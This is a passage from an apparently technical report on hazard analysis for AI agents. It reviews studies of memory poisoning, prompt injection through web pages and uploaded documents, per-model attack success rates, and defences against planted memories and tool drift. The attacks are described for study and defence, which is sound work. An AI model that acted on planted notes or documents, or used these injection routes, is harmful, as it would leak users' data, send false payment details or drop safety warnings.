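Leveson argues that HAZOP and other older methods rest on the outdated assumption that accidents happen because a part fails or an operating condition drifts from its intended value. In systems full of software, losses increasingly come from parts that work as designed but interact badly.

One of Leveson's examples is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. As the operators restarted a reactor, an automatic protection system correctly closed the gas discharge line to keep liquid out of the flare. The closed line also trapped gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The designers and operators had believed that the two chemicals involved would not react together. Earlier tests had supported this belief, but the composition of one of the chemicals had since changed.

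Leveson considers the most scientific comparison to be a 2022 study of a fertilizer plant by Jamal and colleagues. An experienced team ran a HAZOP on the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it went into operation. The team generated 436 actions, and independent reviewers checked its results for gaps. A hydrogen fire later occurred, partly because there was no requirement for a gas supply valve to close when another unit shut down. The HAZOP had not identified the need for that requirement.

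A separate STPA team then analysed the same system without being told about the fire, using only information from before the system began operating. This team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time, and knew the system less well, but it identified the causes of the incident and the corrective actions the plant had needed. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, but the HAZOP was weaker at finding missing control logic, confusing automation and interactions between controllers.

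This result is striking, but it comes from one plant, and the researchers already knew that the HAZOP had missed the cause of an incident there. If HAZOP had prevented a fire that an STPA team would have missed, there would have been no incident to bring that plant into the study in the same way. Leveson, whose accident model is the basis of STPA, acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist and asks for more. Leveson also notes that many published comparisons use an expert HAZOP team and an inexperienced STPA team, which biases them toward HAZOP.

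HAZOP also has a reasonable defence, because a team can apply guidewords to any attribute, including a controller's command. "No" combined with "close the valve" would have described the missing requirement exactly. The British standard for programmable electronics shows that by 2000 HAZOP users were applying it to more than pipes. Leveson herself calls HAZOP "very powerful" because it covers deviations as well as failures. However, this defence relies on the team choosing the right attribute, and the mail assistant's grid left it out.

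Security engineers have their own grid, called STRIDE, a Microsoft method named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst considers these threats for each element of a data-flow diagram. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) had 57 master's students use STRIDE. The students reported fairly few false threats but missed more than half of the real ones. Professionals might do better, but the study shows that working through a grid does not guarantee finding even half of the threats.

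Other evidence shows that structured methods find useful things, but it does not measure what they miss. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified several defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius also applied STPA to a published scenario about overseeing an AI agent, and concluded that it can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. No second team analysed the scenario without STPA, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

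*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three methods to one scenario, a coding agent that an AI developer uses internally. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) looks for missing responsibilities and feedback in documents that describe a planned system. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how control can fail. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how normal variations in everyday work can combine into a problem, even if every control works as designed.

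Each method found a different kind of problem. STECA found gaps in published governance documents, STPA found controls that could act too late, and FRAM found ways safeguards could gradually weaken. An analyst who used only one method would have missed much of this. The team had no reference list of real hazards, so nobody can calculate any method's recall.

Carlucci and colleagues describe their results as "exploratory rather than exhaustive". They expect that different analysts working from the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which make judgements easier to audit but do not remove them. Readers of a finished analysis should ask to see the control structure diagram and the list of losses, because another analyst might have started from different ones.

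They decided against HAZOP because it assumes clear nodes with a clear design intent and does not account for an adversary. This objection seems only half right for the mail assistant. Saving a note and loading a file have clear intents, and each attempt to corrupt those intents with the guidewords revealed an attack. The objection is much stronger for the model's choice of what to do next, because nobody can write down the intended action for every possible context.

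### Language models as analysts

A full grid is tedious to fill in, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same plant diagram and a standard prompt, then compared their worksheets with one written by experts. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they generated were semantically valid.

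The gap between these two results means that a reviewer could easily be misled by such a worksheet, which can look much like an expert's while most of its scenarios are wrong. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which between 7 and 13 would have been valid at the rates in the study. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, and their suggestions varied little. The study tested GPT-4o and other models of similar age, and current models would probably do better.

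A program can at least stop a language model from skipping cells. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026) built an STPA tool that creates a blank cell for every combination of controller, control action and unsafe type. The model must fill each cell with an unsafe action or explain why none applies. The mail assistant's four tools would need 16 cells.

The model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure without such a grid to guide it. If it left out the assistant's ability to save a memory, the tool would create 12 entries instead of 16, and the model would fill in all 12. The report would look complete even though the memory tool was missing. A person should therefore check the control structure against the harness's code before the model starts on the entries.

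Tetteh and colleagues also noticed that researchers use language models to analyse aircraft and medical devices but never analyse the tool itself. They applied STPA to their own kind of tool and derived eight principles for running it safely, such as logging every call to the model and recording which version produced each result. They added these to 21 principles for the analysis, then had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of the 29 principles appeared in the output.

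| Models | Principles for the analysis | Principles for running the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| A weaker pair | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

The choice of model clearly matters, so a coverage claim based on such a tool should name the model. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the instructions given to the models already contained the principles, although a separate test without those instructions surfaced even more hazards of this kind. The count also relied on matching words and phrases, and it agreed only modestly with a language model acting as judge. Most importantly, the score measures recall against a list that the same team wrote, so it cannot show whether the team missed a ninth principle.

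Comparing the results of several models can help find omissions, but differences in wording can look like disagreement. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models because they had given the same controllers different names. Matching entries by shared words fixed that problem but still missed many that meant the same thing. Matching by meaning raised the agreement rate by 43 to 61 percentage points. An analyst who counts differently worded versions of the same entry as separate findings will overestimate how much each model adds.

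One hazard that Tetteh and colleagues derived is a tampered system description that steers the analysis. This could easily happen with the mail assistant if the analyst gives the model real emails or a copy of the memory file as background. Strangers may have written some of that text, and a hostile note in it could lead the model to mark a dangerous cell as "not applicable".

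## Tracing how stored memory acts in later sessions

A guideword can prompt a team to ask what a saved note might do later. To answer, the team has to follow the note across sessions, because its text changes and gradually becomes harder to trace to whoever wrote it. The mail assistant's inventory has a single row for stored memory, but *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory's life into six phases: writing, storage, retrieval, use, sharing and deletion.

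### From a web page to an email

Suppose the developer replaces the assistant's memory file with a larger store. Every night a summariser merges related notes, and for each request the harness loads only the entries that seem relevant. The false bank details for the supplier can still get from a stranger's web page to a colleague in accounts, but they now pass through five stages.

| Stage | What the records can show | What they easily lose |
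|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the page | The address, the time and the full text | Nothing yet |
| The model saves a note | The note, and the session it comes from | The page's address and the text around the claim |
| The summariser merges notes | The merged entry | Which note each statement came from, and how certain it was |
| The harness retrieves the entry | The request and the entries loaded for it | The fact that a stranger supplied part of the text |
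| The assistant sends the email | The recipient and the message | Which loaded entry supplied the bank details |

Some assistants save notes through a tool that the model calls. In others, a separate program called a memory manager reads the conversation and decides what to keep, sometimes after the conversation has ended. An engineer who lists only the agent's tools would miss the memory manager. In both cases, the model reads its whole context at once, so nobody can be sure which passage led to a note. The safest way to record a note's origin is therefore to list every source that was in the context when the model wrote it.

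Merging can also make a claim sound more certain. In an experiment described by Lin and colleagues, users made a claim in one session, and the wording in the stored notes was sometimes more confident than the users' own. When the experimenters edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less in a new session. In the mail assistant, merging could change "a website gives this account number for the supplier" to "the supplier's account number is this".

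The chance that an agent loads a stored entry in a later session depends on the retrieval rule. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted notes meant to trigger actions and then gave the agents unrelated requests. When a language model chose which memories to load, it loaded the planted note 13% to 18% of the time. When the system loaded the five entries most similar to the request, the planted note was among them 98% to 99% of the time. An inventory that lists only "memory store" omits this difference, so it should also state the retrieval rule.

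Deleting the original note may not undo its effects. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that learned new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful skills restored little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them restored more. To undo the effects of the false bank details, the developer would need a record of every entry that the summariser built from the note.

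### What the percentages count

Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether an attacker who controlled only a document could get an assistant to save a false note about its user, and whether the note would affect a later session. They report that GPT-5.5 saved the note up to 99.8% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%, and that the assistants took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases.

The results of *Hidden in Memory* show that the model acted on the planted note in 60% to 89% of agent tasks where the note was already in its context and the user's request was on a related subject. The full paper's abstract therefore describes this range correctly, as a rate "among successful retrievals". The conference abstract instead says "among successful injections", and the introduction gives the range as a retrieval rate.

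The team created the notes in this test by asking each model outright to save the attacker's text, not by running the attack. If a model refused, they used a more compliant model's wording. This let them compare models on equal numbers of notes, but the 60% to 89% does not show how often an attack would get a note saved.

To find that out, one has to multiply the rates for the three stages:

$$P(\text{written, retrieved and used}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{written and retrieved})$$

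The formula does not assume that the stages are independent, because each rate counts only the cases that passed the stage before. Pulipaka and colleagues also ran the attack from start to finish, with these results for notes meant to trigger actions and later requests on a related subject:

| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Used, if retrieved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% |
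| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 3.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of the ready-made notes, but the attack got it to save only three notes in 100 attempts, so the full attack succeeded 3% of the time. Its two perfect scores are based on only those three notes. Confusing retrievals with injections would change the result by only a few percentage points, since the agents retrieved nearly every related note, but leaving out the writing stage would make the risk for Sonnet look twenty times as high.

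The rates being multiplied also have to come from the same kind of note. The 99.8% rate is for notes about a user's beliefs and preferences, which are easier to plant than notes that trigger actions. Multiplying 99.8% by the rate at which GPT-5.5 acted on the ready-made notes gives 79%, well above the measured 65%.

Results from other studies need the same careful reading. Lin and colleagues cite an attack called InjecMEM that succeeded in 76.6% of the cases where the agent retrieved the planted memory, but in only 35.6% of all cases.

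The route should stay on the list even though the overall rate is low. The rate for Sonnet rose from 3% to 8% when the attacker could try several versions of the document, and a note that gets through can affect many later sessions.

### When the investigator blames the model

After an incident, investigators have to trace the action back to its cause. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied a group of three agents that share a document store and write financial or medical reports. The attacker uploads one document that looks like company policy, and the agents then include customer or patient identifiers in their reports, which the rules forbid.

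The team applied three published methods for explaining agent failures to 64 such cases, all caused by the planted document. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory, and the third returned "memory_ambiguous" for every case. Even the best method was right only half the time. The abstract describes all 64 cases as attributed to the model, which is true of only the first method.

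Ahad and colleagues call this the Misattribution Gap. An organisation that blames the model will retrain it and leave the document in place, so the problem returns. A list arranged by layer can encourage this mistake, because the fault appears in the model's output while its cause is in the memory layer. Recording both layers for each item makes the mistake less likely.

They also prove that any session logs from an agent with a poisoned memory could equally have come from a badly trained model with a clean one. This is a fair point about logs, but they extend it to all testing of the model, which seems too strong because a tester can run the same model with an empty memory. If the bad behaviour continues, the model or something else in its context is probably at fault, and if it stops, the tester should look in the memory. The reasoning text can also help, since in 59 of 65 cases the model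 cited the planted document as the rule it was following.

Ahad and colleagues looked for the document responsible by removing one entry at a time and rerunning the agents until the violation stopped. This identified the right entry in 21 of 24 cases, with no false alarms in 14 clean ones. In the three cases where it failed, one model kept including patient identifiers after the document was removed. The team attributes this to medical vocabulary that had built up in the store from earlier sessions.

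### Replaying a task with one note changed

In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of test into a score for each retrieved memory. They pause the agent just before it acts and make two copies of the situation. In one copy, they neutralise a single memory by having a language model rewrite it to remove anything that looks harmful and keep the rest. Both copies then run to the end of the task with the same tools, settings and random seed, so any difference between them should be due to that memory.

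The memory drift score has four parts, each of which is 0 or 1:

- **Action change** is 1 if the agent's next step uses a different tool, different inputs or a different sequence of calls.
- **Attack removal** is 1 if an attack succeeded in the original run and failed in the changed one.
- **Violation removal** is 1 if the agent broke a policy in the original run only.
- **Task recovery** is 1 if the user's task failed in the original run and succeeded in the changed one.

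The team runs each comparison three times and takes a majority vote on each part of the score. For the note with false bank details, the score might be (1, 1, 0, 1), meaning that the email changes, the attack fails, neither run breaks a stated policy, and the colleague gets the right details.

Picking out the most suspicious memory may not identify the cause of an attack, because content alone does not show whether the agent would have acted differently without a given memory. Pan and colleagues give the example of an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. One is harmless but contains unusual text, closely matches the request and receives a lot of the model's attention. Another looks routine but supplies a payment address that belongs to the attacker. Only neutralising the routine-looking memory stops the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

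Experiments with mail assistants support this. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) asked a language model to look for prompt injection in malicious emails. The model detected 85% of the emails that gave blunt orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

Replaying the rest of a task for every memory is too slow to do while a user waits, so DriftGuard does the replays in advance and trains a small language model on the resulting scores. The model then predicts each memory's score before the agent acts. This adds about 1.5 seconds per task, while direct replay takes roughly twenty times as long.

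Across nine combinations of attack and benchmark, the DriftGuard defence reduced attack success rates from 20–77% to 3–6%. The agents also completed more of their users' tasks with it than without protection.

It is less reliable at identifying the responsible memory. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, and a threshold that wrongly flags one harmless memory in ten, it found 55% to 73% of the responsible memories on three benchmarks. The best general-purpose model found 40% to 56%. On the hardest benchmark, only about 4% of memories were responsible, so roughly four in five of the flagged memories would be harmless. An agent can tolerate some unnecessary rewriting, but an investigator looking for the memory to delete would have to check many harmless ones.

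Neutralising also works only if the rewriter can identify something to remove. The note about quarterly invoices that led the assistant to email a contract summary to a colleague is true and contains nothing harmful, so a rewriter would leave it unchanged and the two runs would match. An investigator should therefore also try deleting the note, although the agent may then behave differently simply because it lacks information it needed.

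### Notes that act together

Testing five retrieved memories one at a time takes five replays. But any combination of them might be responsible for the agent's action, and five memories have $2^5 - 1 = 31$ non-empty subsets. Running each test three times then takes 93 replays instead of 15 at every step where the agent acts, and with twenty memories the number of subsets rises to 1,048,575.

Single replays find some joint causes. Suppose one note gives the supplier's new account number, another says that the accounts department has approved the change, and the assistant emails the details only when it has both. Deleting either note stops the email, so the replays identify each as a cause. But if two notes contain the same false number, deleting one leaves the other, the email still goes out, and single replays identify neither as a cause. This could easily happen when the summariser copies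 a note into a merged entry and keeps the original.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture interactions between memories. They cite MemCollusion, an attack that combines fragments that look harmless individually. Neutralising might miss even an attack that needs both notes in a pair, because neither note would appear to need rewriting.

An investigator who already knows what went wrong doesn't need to test all 31 subsets. They can delete the notes one at a time, leaving each one out if the harm continues and putting it back if the harm stops. After five replays, removing any of the remaining notes would stop the harm. If either of the two notes with the false number was enough to cause the harm, the first pass would find one of them, and a second pass without that note would find the other. The method assumes that the harm, once gone, does not return when more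 notes are deleted. Each replay may also need repeating because a model's output can vary between runs.

Someone claiming coverage before any incident can't use this shortcut, because there is no known harm to test for. They would have to try combinations of notes against many possible requests and look for any unwanted change. Even testing every subset would not be enough, because order can matter too. Lin and colleagues describe experiments in which the order of merging changed an agent's later behaviour, although every memory was valid. A realistic claim would be that testers had tried each note alone, and perhaps every pair, on a stated set of tasks.

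### Keeping the origin and screening what is saved

The investigation is much easier if each entry carries a label showing where it came from. An earlier defence that Ahad and colleagues tested kept such labels only within a session. It lost the label in 101 of 110 cases when the next session began, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

They instead stored the label with the entry and added a filter that removed instructions about which data fields to include from any externally supplied document the agents retrieved. This blocked the attack in 107 of the 110 cases. The label can still disappear if a summariser copies an external document into a new entry and the system marks that entry as internal, as could happen with the mail assistant's nightly summariser. An attacker could also reword the instructions so that the filter no longer recognised them.

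Lin and colleagues describe three systems that try to keep the origin through such changes:

- **TMA-NM** ties an entry's authority to its verified source, so that a summary cannot gain authority its sources lacked. It depends on correct labels at the start.
- **MemLineage** keeps signed records of how each entry was derived and checks them before sensitive actions. Its guarantee fails if the measured link between a source and a derived entry is too weak.
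- **LinEra** counts everything the model could see while writing an entry as one of its sources. If someone deletes a source, every entry derived from it becomes unreadable.

LinEra's rule is the safest, but it can erase a large share of the derived memories. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of them when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. A developer who wants a useful record of origin should therefore let the summariser read only a little text at once.

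Another approach is to stop bad notes from entering the store. Pulipaka and colleagues added an instruction not to save memories based only on outside documents. A simple version hardly helped GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of the planted notes about beliefs and preferences. An automatically improved version cut this to 1.2%, but the rate rose to 15.2% against an attack adapted to the defence. On Kimi-K2.6, the adapted attack raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%.

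Torres and colleagues tested a more elaborate screen, AM-Sentry, on assistants that handle email and calendars. Without it, their attack got about 98% of its notes into memory, and the average activation rate was about 60%. In the strictest version of AM-Sentry, a language model scores each proposed note on seven points, including its source and the harm it could do, and a second model checks whether the first has been manipulated. Another check examines each note when the agent retrieves it. Together, these checks reduced the attack's average success to under 12% on three of the four models and to 20% on Llama 3.1 8B, with little loss of usefulness. The team chose the scoring weights by intuition and did not test attackers who knew about the screen. Given how much adaptation helped the attack on Kimi-K2.6, the results may not hold against a determined attacker.

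The false bank details are hard for any screen to catch because they are a plain but untrue statement. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that such statements can pass content checks, and that penalising untrusted sources more heavily can also exclude correct information from those sources. Nobody can tell from the note's text whether the account number is right, so the assistant's developer would need to require a check with the supplier before anyone pays.

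## Testing for memories that shift the model's internal representations

A call to the supplier would expose a note with false bank details, but fact-checking would not catch the note about quarterly invoices, because it contains nothing false. In the earlier, invented example, that note still led the assistant to email a contract summary nobody had requested. Experiments have since shown that true and harmless preferences can change what an agent does in unrelated tasks. In at least one model, such preferences also shift the internal state in the same direction as an explicit instruction would.

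If many different notes affect the model through a few internal directions, a developer could list those directions instead of the notes.

### Activations, directions and steering vectors

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers update one after another. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, has 48 layers and uses 5,120 numbers per token, so each list is a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that researchers interpret this space through its directions, each of which may correspond to some feature of the text or of the model's behaviour. A point's projection onto a direction is how far along that direction the point lies, found by dropping a perpendicular from the point to the line.

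A steering vector is a direction associated with a behaviour. Researchers usually compute it by running the model under two opposite instructions and subtracting one set of average activations from the other:

$$v = \bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}$$

Suppose a model has only two activations. The mail assistant's send tool has a setting for how to scan attachments, "quick" or "full", and the developer records the activations just before the model picks a value. In two tests with the instruction to be quick, the activations are (5, 1) and (7, 3), which average (6, 2). In two tests with the instruction to be thorough, they are (2, −3) and (4, −1), which average (3, −2). The steering vector is the first average minus the second, (3, 4), and its length is 5. Adding it to the activations while the model runs should make "quick" more likely, and subtracting it should make "full" more likely.

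The vector can also measure what a memory does. Say the activations are (4, 0) with no memory and (6, 1) after the harness loads a note that the user hates queues. The note has shifted them by (2, 1), and the projection of that shift is

$$\frac{2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4}{5} = 2.$$

So the note has moved the model's internal representation two units toward "be quick", although it contains no instruction. A shift of (4, −3) would be more than twice as long, but its projection onto this direction is zero, so a developer who measured only this direction would miss it.

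### Personal preferences that change tool calls

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personal memories change the settings an agent chooses in professional tasks. The benchmark has 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five tendencies (impatience, thrift, minimalism, comfort with risk and self-reliance) and seven fields, from marketing to healthcare. In one scenario, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue using a tool that offers "quick" or "comprehensive" data validation. One of its memories is that the user likes to skim novels, which is irrelevant to how thoroughly the catalogue should be checked.

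The team ran each scenario with no memories, with five or six neutral ones, and with five or six that reflected one tendency, which they call biased. The neutral memories had the same format, length and level of detail as the biased ones. Let $P^*$ be the tool's critical parameters, meaning the settings for which a bad value could harm performance, safety, security or legal compliance. Let $D_c$ be the critical parameters that changed for the worse under condition $c$, compared with the run without memories. The degradation rate and the drift are then

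$$r_c = \frac{|D_c|}{|P^*|}, \qquad \Delta = r_{\text{biased}} - r_{\text{neutral}}.$$

If a tool has four critical parameters, and the biased memories worsen two of them while the neutral memories worsen none, the drift is 0.5. Dabas and colleagues ran five trials per scenario and scored them with fixed rules instead of a language model.

| Model | Neutral memories | Biased memories | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
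| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

These rates are high partly because Dabas and colleagues selected scenarios that maximized drift. A language model revised each scenario over four attempts, with feedback on how far GPT-5.2 had drifted, and they kept the attempt with the highest score. A person then checked that the scenario was realistic and the memories irrelevant. The results therefore show how susceptible the models are in bad cases, and the team does not estimate how often drift happens to real users. Six of the other seven models drifted more than GPT-5.2, so the scenarios do not just exploit a quirk of that model.

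The language model that wrote the memories could see the tool's definition, so a memory might contain the tool's own word for a bad setting. To rule this out, the team gave each scenario memories written for a different scenario with the same tendency, and checked that they contained no words from the request or the tool's settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift (0.63 instead of 0.74), but GPT-5.4 kept only 41% (0.18 instead of 0.43). Shared words therefore explain much of the effect in GPT-5.4 but little of it in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

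The drift persisted when the memories passed through three widely used memory systems, which automatically select what to store and retrieve. With biased memories, the degradation rate was 0.35 to 0.41 for GPT-5.4 and 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The memory systems often dropped the personal context when they stored a memory, so a habit at the dinner table became a general preference for speed.

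In the impatience scenarios, biasing only a quarter of Gemini's memories raised its degradation rate from 0.07 to 0.88. GPT-5.4's rate reached just 0.31 with all its memories biased, although it is 0.48 in the main results for the same scenarios. When the models were free to ask a question before calling the tool, Kimi-K2.5 asked one in 32% of runs and six other models did so in 1% to 11%.

*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump in failures caused by tool-call drift, from 5.1% without memory to over 50% with it. The tests included OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers. The two teams share a member, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

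All eight models in the table have newer successors. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested some more recent models for a related failure, in which a stored preference causes later answers to omit important information. With the memory "prefers short, simple answers", the share of answers that missed a critical point rose from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna, from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5, and from 16% to 64% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These results suggest that newer models can be much less affected, though not immune. However, this test is milder than one that uses a preference for skimming novels, because a preference for short answers is at least relevant to how an assistant should answer.

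Cahyono also showed that an outsider can plant such a preference by adding a line for AI assistants to a web page that the user asks the assistant to summarise. In every test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved a note that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. In later conversations, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's missed a critical point. When a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini answered "Under an eave or awning" and left out the danger of carbon monoxide. The same page did not change the later answers of GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5.

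### Inside Llama-3.3-70B

To find out why the memories had this effect, Dabas and colleagues examined the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from December 2024. They wrote the beginning of each tool call for the model, up to a critical parameter, so that the next token would set its value. For each of the five tendencies, they computed a steering vector from opposite instructions, such as to favour speed or to favour thoroughness in every tool call. Then they removed those instructions and measured how far the memories alone moved the activations:

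$$\pi = \frac{(a_{\text{memory}} - a_{\text{no memory}}) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Dabas and colleagues applied the calculation from the two-number example at every layer. For all five tendencies, the biased memories produced a larger projection than the neutral ones, and the gap widened in the middle and late layers. The researchers therefore describe the biased memories as implicit steering vectors.

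A projection shows only a correlation, so the team also intervened on the activations. In 66 scenarios where biased memories had worsened the tool call, they pushed the activations in the opposite direction. They computed the vector for each scenario from the other scenarios with the same tendency, so that it could not encode that scenario's own answer. The push restored the correct value in 49 of the 66 scenarios (74%).

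Dabas and colleagues conclude that this direction "causally controls the drifted parameter". Their experiment shows that a push along the direction can change the parameter, but it is weaker evidence that the memories changed the parameter through the same direction. Pushing a model toward thoroughness would probably restore a thorough setting whatever had changed it. A stricter test would remove only the part of the shift that the memory added along the direction, and compare the result with an equally large push in a random direction, but the main text reports neither the removal nor the comparison.

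The team also measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when computing the next one. With biased memories, attention moved toward the memories and away from the tool's description, the user's request and the part of the call already written. Memories that shared words with the parameter received the most attention. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced Llama's drift from 0.33 to 0.24, so about 70% of the effect did not depend on the shared words.

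All this internal evidence comes from one older model, which also had the lowest degradation rate of the eight models when given biased memories. Dabas and colleagues warn that the mechanism may differ in other architectures. Written reasoning provides some evidence that memories affect more than the final answer. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that stored attributes such as a user's age or occupation changed the reasoning of four models, even when their answers looked plausible.

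### Two defences

Dabas and colleagues first tried instructing the model to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones. This instruction reduced GPT-5.4's degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 for neutral memories.

The paper then tests a filter in front of the agent, a small language model that keeps only the memories relevant to the request. The filter removed every biased memory in the benchmark, which is unsurprising because the benchmark deliberately uses personal memories that are far removed from its professional tasks. On 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. One relevant memory was that the user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, which matters for planning meals because it implies a vegetarian diet. A filter strict enough to stop drift would therefore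 also discard memories that users want the agent to apply.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose a defence called MemGate, a small neural network that weakens the parts of a retrieved memory that do not suit the task. On OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini, MemGate reduced the rate at which memories leaked into unrelated subjects from 27.0% to 3.5%.

### A hazard without a row of its own

Tool drift is a problem for anyone listing an agent's attack surface, because the list already includes every part of it. The inventory has a row for the memory file. The note is true, came from the user and contains no instruction. The scan setting is a documented parameter, and "quick" is a legitimate value for it. The harness loads the note and carries out the call as designed. The danger lies in the relation between a particular note, a particular parameter and a particular model's learned associations.

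The developer also can't identify the dangerous notes by tracing data through the code, because the path from the memory file to the scan setting is the same one that connects every note to every parameter.

The developer could list every pair of a note and a critical parameter. With 200 notes and 15 critical parameters, there are 3,000 pairs. Testing each pair five times would take 15,000 runs for a single kind of request, plus runs without the note for comparison. The developer could start with parameters that involve a common personal trade-off, such as cost against quality. (A later section covers Dabas and colleagues' scan of 6,062 public tools for such parameters.) The list would be complete for the stated notes and tools, but only tests can show which pairs are harmful, and the developer has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

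### How far text and steering are equivalent

Listing directions would be much less work if each note had the same effect inside the model whatever the user asked. Some theoretical results seem to support this. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that text in the context has the same effect on a simplified model as a small change to its weights. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends this to the kind of layer used in current models, and shows that under a mild condition a change to the weights can reproduce the text's effect exactly.

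However, the required change depends on the rest of the context and on the token the model is processing. A note about invoices therefore corresponds to a different change for every token, and no single fixed entry can describe it. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) similarly treats a prompt as steering whose strength varies from token to token, which a constant vector cannot reproduce.

However, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt can produce exactly the activations that steering produces. The possible prompts are countable, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector moves the activations to a place between those points with probability one. Searches for matching prompts in three models also found none.

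So a defender who steers a model into a dangerous state in the laboratory may have created a state that no memory can reach. But the theorem covers only exact matches. A memory needs only to bring the activations close enough for the model to choose "quick" instead of "full", and the theorem does not rule that out.

Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, measured how much of a memory a fixed vector can hold. Jumle told two small Qwen models something about a user, stored the resulting change in activations, and added it back in a later conversation without the text. The models properly used a fact such as the name of the user's dog in 96% to 98% of replies when it was in the context, but in at most 15% when they had only the stored vector. When the vector was added at higher strengths, they mostly repeated the dog's name over and over.

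The vector preserved general leanings, such as being vegetarian, somewhat better. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well replies suited the user, it raised the average by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 for the text itself. This gain appeared only in a narrow range of vector strengths, and its size depended on which language model judged the replies.

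Jumle's explanation is that attention recomputes a text's effect for each new question, while a stored vector keeps only the part of that effect common to all questions. This fits the tool-drift results well. Impatience pushes the model the same way in many tasks, so a direction can represent it. The supplier's false account number matters only when somebody asks how to pay, so even a perfect list of directions would be of little use for finding such notes.

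A direction's label can also be misleading. Jumle stored "I can't stand jazz music" in several ways. Subtracting the activations for "I'm a huge jazz fan" gave a vector that steered replies away from jazz. Subtracting the average for similar statements about rock, classical music and other genres gave a vector that steered replies toward jazz, because it represented the subject but not the dislike. An entry in a list of directions should therefore state exactly what the researchers subtracted.

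### Why no list of directions is known to be complete

Dabas and colleagues used five directions because they chose to study five tendencies. Other researchers have compiled much longer lists of persona directions, which are steering vectors for character traits or roles.

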